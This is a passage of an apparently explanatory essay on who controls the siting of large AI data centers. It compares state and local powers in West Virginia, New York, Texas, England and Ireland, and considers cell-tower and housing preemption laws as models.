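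The dispute has spread to the state capital. Democratic legislators held a press conference near the site, where their House leader, Sean Hornbuckle, promised to prevent a "hostile takeover" of local communities. Some conservative Republicans oppose a different project, a high-voltage line that critics suspect will mainly carry power to data centers in northern Virginia. One of these Republicans put the line's cost to West Virginia ratepayers at almost $960 million, Schulz reports in *Lawmakers Increasingly Voice Opposition To Energy Projects*. Their complaint is much like Tucker County's, because in both cases local people would bear the burden of a project that benefits people elsewhere. Many of the people a data center affects live outside the state as well as outside the county.

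### New York's pause

New York, by contrast, has used its power to restrict data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide pause on large data centers. Her order stops the state's environmental agency from processing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts applications that the agency had already judged complete, as well as data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

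The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year. On October 6, after meeting farmers near a proposed project in Dutchess County, she defended the pause and said the state was still developing its rules, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026).

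The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. It would pause state permits for one year for data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Lawyers at Hodgson Russ wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that they expected Hochul to veto it by the end of the year. Until she vetoes it, a developer can't be sure of avoiding a pause by shrinking a project to 49 MW.

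The order doesn't change local permitting. A town that wants a 60 MW data center can still rezone land for it and negotiate payments. But if the project needs a state environmental permit and its application wasn't complete in time, the project has to wait, because the order has no exemption for willing towns. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's opponent in the election for governor, argued that local governments should be free to make deals with technology companies if the economic benefits are large enough. Business groups also warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

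Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a data center in a willing town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

New York's best reason for overruling a town that is willing to host a data center is the power grid. By May 2026, requests to connect data centers in the state totaled almost 12,000 MW, including more than 8,000 MW requested in 2025. A town can accept noise on behalf of its own residents, but it has no standing to accept higher electricity bills for everyone else. Still, a pause on environmental permits is an imprecise way to protect ratepayers, because it delays data centers that would pay their full costs and allows a 45 MW project to proceed even if it shifts its costs to others.

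Another part of the order strengthens local governments instead of overruling them. It directed the state's economic development agency to publish guidance by mid-September on negotiating with developers. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* also describes a possible state fund for grid improvements that data center applicants would pay into in advance.

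### Texas pulls both ways

San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers on June 16, 2026. Its council voted 4–3 to define them in the zoning code and allow them nowhere in the city, according to Katlyn Ma's *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (2026). Nobody had proposed one inside the city limits, but developers had proposed at least two on unincorporated land nearby.

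San Marcos is one of 352 Texas cities with home rule, which lets them write their own zoning codes. Texas counties have much less power. After Hill County passed a moratorium on data centers, a developer sued it for $100 million. In June the county replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements, Goldenstein (2026) reports in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. Commissioners in Hood County dropped their attempt to pass one after state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general whether counties may impose moratoriums.

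Bettencourt told Katlyn Ma that he planned to challenge the San Marcos ban too. He cited a 2025 law that restricts indefinite moratoria on certain kinds of development, and a 2023 law, which critics call the "Death Star" law, that bars cities from contradicting state law. The city can answer that its ban is a permanent zoning decision, made under a power that the state gives it, and not a moratorium. A court might still decide that the ban has the same effect on a landowner as a moratorium.

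Even if San Marcos wins, other places may not be able to copy it. Houston has no zoning, and about half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits.

On August 3, less than two months after the San Marcos vote, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to audit the data centers seeking a grid connection before approving any more of them, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* reports that Abbott said the surge in demand could make the grid less reliable. The order could delay about 300 large projects but doesn't cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

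A Texas developer could therefore have had an ally in the state senate against a city's ban and still been held up by the governor's order. *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) describes calls from both parties for limits on data centers' water and power use, but reports that divisions among state leaders had kept most of these efforts from making much progress.

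### What Washington leaves to zoning

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national AI legislation that would have Congress override many state laws about AI itself but leave zoning powers in place, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes. An executive order from December 2025 had already ruled out a proposal to override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

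On August 31, President Trump said communities that refuse data centers would "end up being backwards and poor," Reason reports. In July 2025, his administration ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. Both measures concern federal rules, so developers would still have to comply with county zoning.

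The federal government has more freedom on its own land, where local zoning generally has little force. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Using federal land avoids a zoning dispute, but neighbors may still hear the cooling fans and draw power from the same grid as the data center.

Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to override zoning on private land across the country. It did something similar for cell towers.

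### Cell towers as a middle course

By the mid-1990s, wireless companies needed thousands of new towers, and many communities didn't want them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left the decision on each tower with local governments but limited how they could refuse. A company that thinks a refusal breaks the law has 30 days to sue, and the court has to hear the case quickly.

The table shows how the main rules might apply to data centers.

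| Rule for cell towers | Version for data centers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules can't prohibit wireless service, even in effect | A municipality can't ban data centers everywhere | A distant data center can serve local users, but a distant tower can't |
| Officials must decide in a reasonable time | A deadline for each application | Long moratoria might break the rule |
| Refusals must be in writing, with substantial evidence | The same | Voters don't give reasons |
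| Officials can't refuse because of radio emissions that meet federal limits | They can't refuse over a harm that meets a national limit | No national noise limit for data centers exists |

The rule on written reasons would probably be the easiest to copy. In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), the city council in Roswell, Georgia, refused to let a company build a cell tower and sent a letter that gave no reasons. The council published detailed minutes 26 days later, when the company had four days left to sue. The US Supreme Court held that a city may give its reasons in a separate document but must publish them at essentially the same time as the refusal.

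A rule like this would let a council refuse a data center because noise measurements showed the site was too close to homes. It would expose a council that had promised, before reading any applications, to reject them all, as the mayor of Monroe Township, New Jersey, allegedly did. Residents would also benefit, because a council that has to publish its evidence can't easily rely on private talks with a developer.

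A deadline for local decisions would help developers most. In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission set standard limits of 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. A large data center probably needs longer, since its water use and power supply are much harder to study. A fair deadline would start only when the developer had disclosed the project's peak water and power needs, so withholding them would delay the decision.

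The ban on prohibiting service is the hardest to adapt to data centers. Congress could justify it for cell towers because a town without one might have no signal, even for people passing through, but a town doesn't need its own data center to have access to AI. Congress could instead require every state to provide enough sites and let the state decide which places are suitable. But officials would then have to forecast how many sites are enough, which they are badly placed to do.

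Requiring written reasons and evidence for a refusal to be valid would also create a problem for votes like the one in Trenton, Ohio, because a referendum on a single project may not meet that requirement. Congress would have to either exempt public votes, which would leave a large gap in the rule, or overrule them, which would anger the people who had just voted.

### England and Ireland

In England, local councils decide most planning applications, but national ministers can take over individual cases. They can "call in" an application before the council decides it, or take over the appeal if the council refuses and the developer challenges the decision. Since January 2026, data center developers have also been able to ask ministers to treat a project as nationally significant infrastructure. If ministers agree, the application goes to them instead of the council, though the council can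 still submit evidence about local effects.

Ministers have used these powers to approve data centers that councils had refused. In 2025 they allowed a 90 MW data center on a former landfill site near Iver, west of London, against the wishes of Buckinghamshire Council. Campaigners sued, and in January 2026 the government conceded it had made a legal error in handling the project's environmental effects. Taking a decision away from a council may therefore not save time if ministers skip work the council would have had to do.

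Under the English system, ministers consider a particular site, usually after a public inquiry in which residents and the council can question the developer's evidence. Ministers must publish their reasons. West Virginia's HB 2014 instead removes the local rules for every project above a certain size, wherever it is.

In Ireland, access to the grid often matters more than planning permission. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy that requires new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity they request. They must also eventually cover 80% of their yearly electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

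A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. It would have to provide 100 MW of its own generation or storage, and enough new renewable sources to supply about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year. Supplying that from wind turbines that average 30% of their maximum output would take about 270 MW of capacity. A developer that can't arrange this can't build the data center, even if the local council strongly supports it.

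The Irish rules address a national problem at the national level without requiring the government to judge whether the country needs more AI. They can also create a local problem, because the cheapest reliable generation may be a gas plant beside the data center, which would bring the neighbors more noise and exhaust than a grid connection. Local planners still need the power to address those effects.

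Irish ministers can overrule councils as well. In 2022, councillors in South Dublin voted for a development plan that barred new data centers from their area. The minister responsible for planning ordered the council to reverse the ban because it conflicted with national policy.

### How well does the housing example fit?

Supporters of preemption often point to housing. Many American cities have used zoning to keep out apartments and backyard homes, which helps existing owners and makes housing scarce across a region. Several states have responded by limiting what cities can refuse. Reason credits such laws with enabling more backyard homes, apartments on former commercial land and mixed-use buildings, though the results vary by state. In California, permits for backyard homes rose from a little over 1,000 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2022, after the state removed a series of local restrictions.

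The argument for state override is partly the same for housing and data centers. Each suburb would prefer that other suburbs build the apartments, just as each town near a grid bottleneck may hope that another town will refuse data centers. A state can stop towns from shifting these burdens onto one another.

But most people who need a home in California already live there and can vote for state legislators, while a data center's users are scattered across the country and abroad. In the earlier example of a data center that provides $1 billion a year in benefits, West Virginia's 1.8 million residents would get about $5 million, so their state government has only slightly more reason than a county to care about distant users. Its stronger motive, like a county's, is tax revenue. A state that keeps half of the new revenue and leaves the neighbors with the noise may be repeating the county's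 mistake on a larger scale.

The harms also differ, since one backyard home adds a little traffic and some shade, while a hyperscale campus can lower the value of houses a mile away. Preventing a city from banning backyard homes doesn't justify forcing a county to accept a hyperscale campus without any noise limit.

The housing laws that work best also leave cities with rules to enforce. A California city can still apply objective standards to a backyard home, such as a height limit, but it can't reject one because the neighbors dislike it. A state could do the same for data centers by requiring each region to set aside suitable industrial land and automatically approve projects there that meet published limits on noise, light and water use. Residents could no longer block a project on that land if it met the limits, but they would keep the protection those limits provide.

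### Capture, distrust and state politics

Moving a decision to the state makes lobbying easier for developers. A developer that might otherwise need approval from several county boards has to persuade only one legislature, and residents of a rural county can't easily attend hearings in the capital. This is a common route to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the officials who are meant to regulate it.

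HB 2014 frees companies from local rules if they meet a size threshold, which is a large benefit for very little in return. But it also bans local tax deals and requires companies to pay for the utility equipment that serves them, provisions the industry probably would have left out if it had written the whole law.

Overrides can also make people trust their government less. Residents who lose at a hearing have at least had a chance to question the developer. In Tucker County, the state has taken the decision away from local government, and residents who turned to the air permit found parts of the application blacked out. They may reasonably suspect that the missing parts matter, even if the redactions protect trade secrets. A state would lose little by holding a hearing near the site and publishing the emissions data before overruling a local refusal.

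For developers, the biggest problem may be that state politicians increasingly agree with the local opposition. Reason, which supports building data centers, argues that preemption is unlikely to help them because "states and localities are joining in one crackdown." In housing, by contrast, state legislators have tended to be friendlier to construction than city councils. More than two-thirds of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, so a candidate for governor has little to gain by promising to force one on a town.

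Stronger state control can leave a developer worse off. If one county refuses a data center, the developer can try another. But after Governor Hochul's order, a developer with an incomplete application for a 50 MW project had nowhere in New York to take it.
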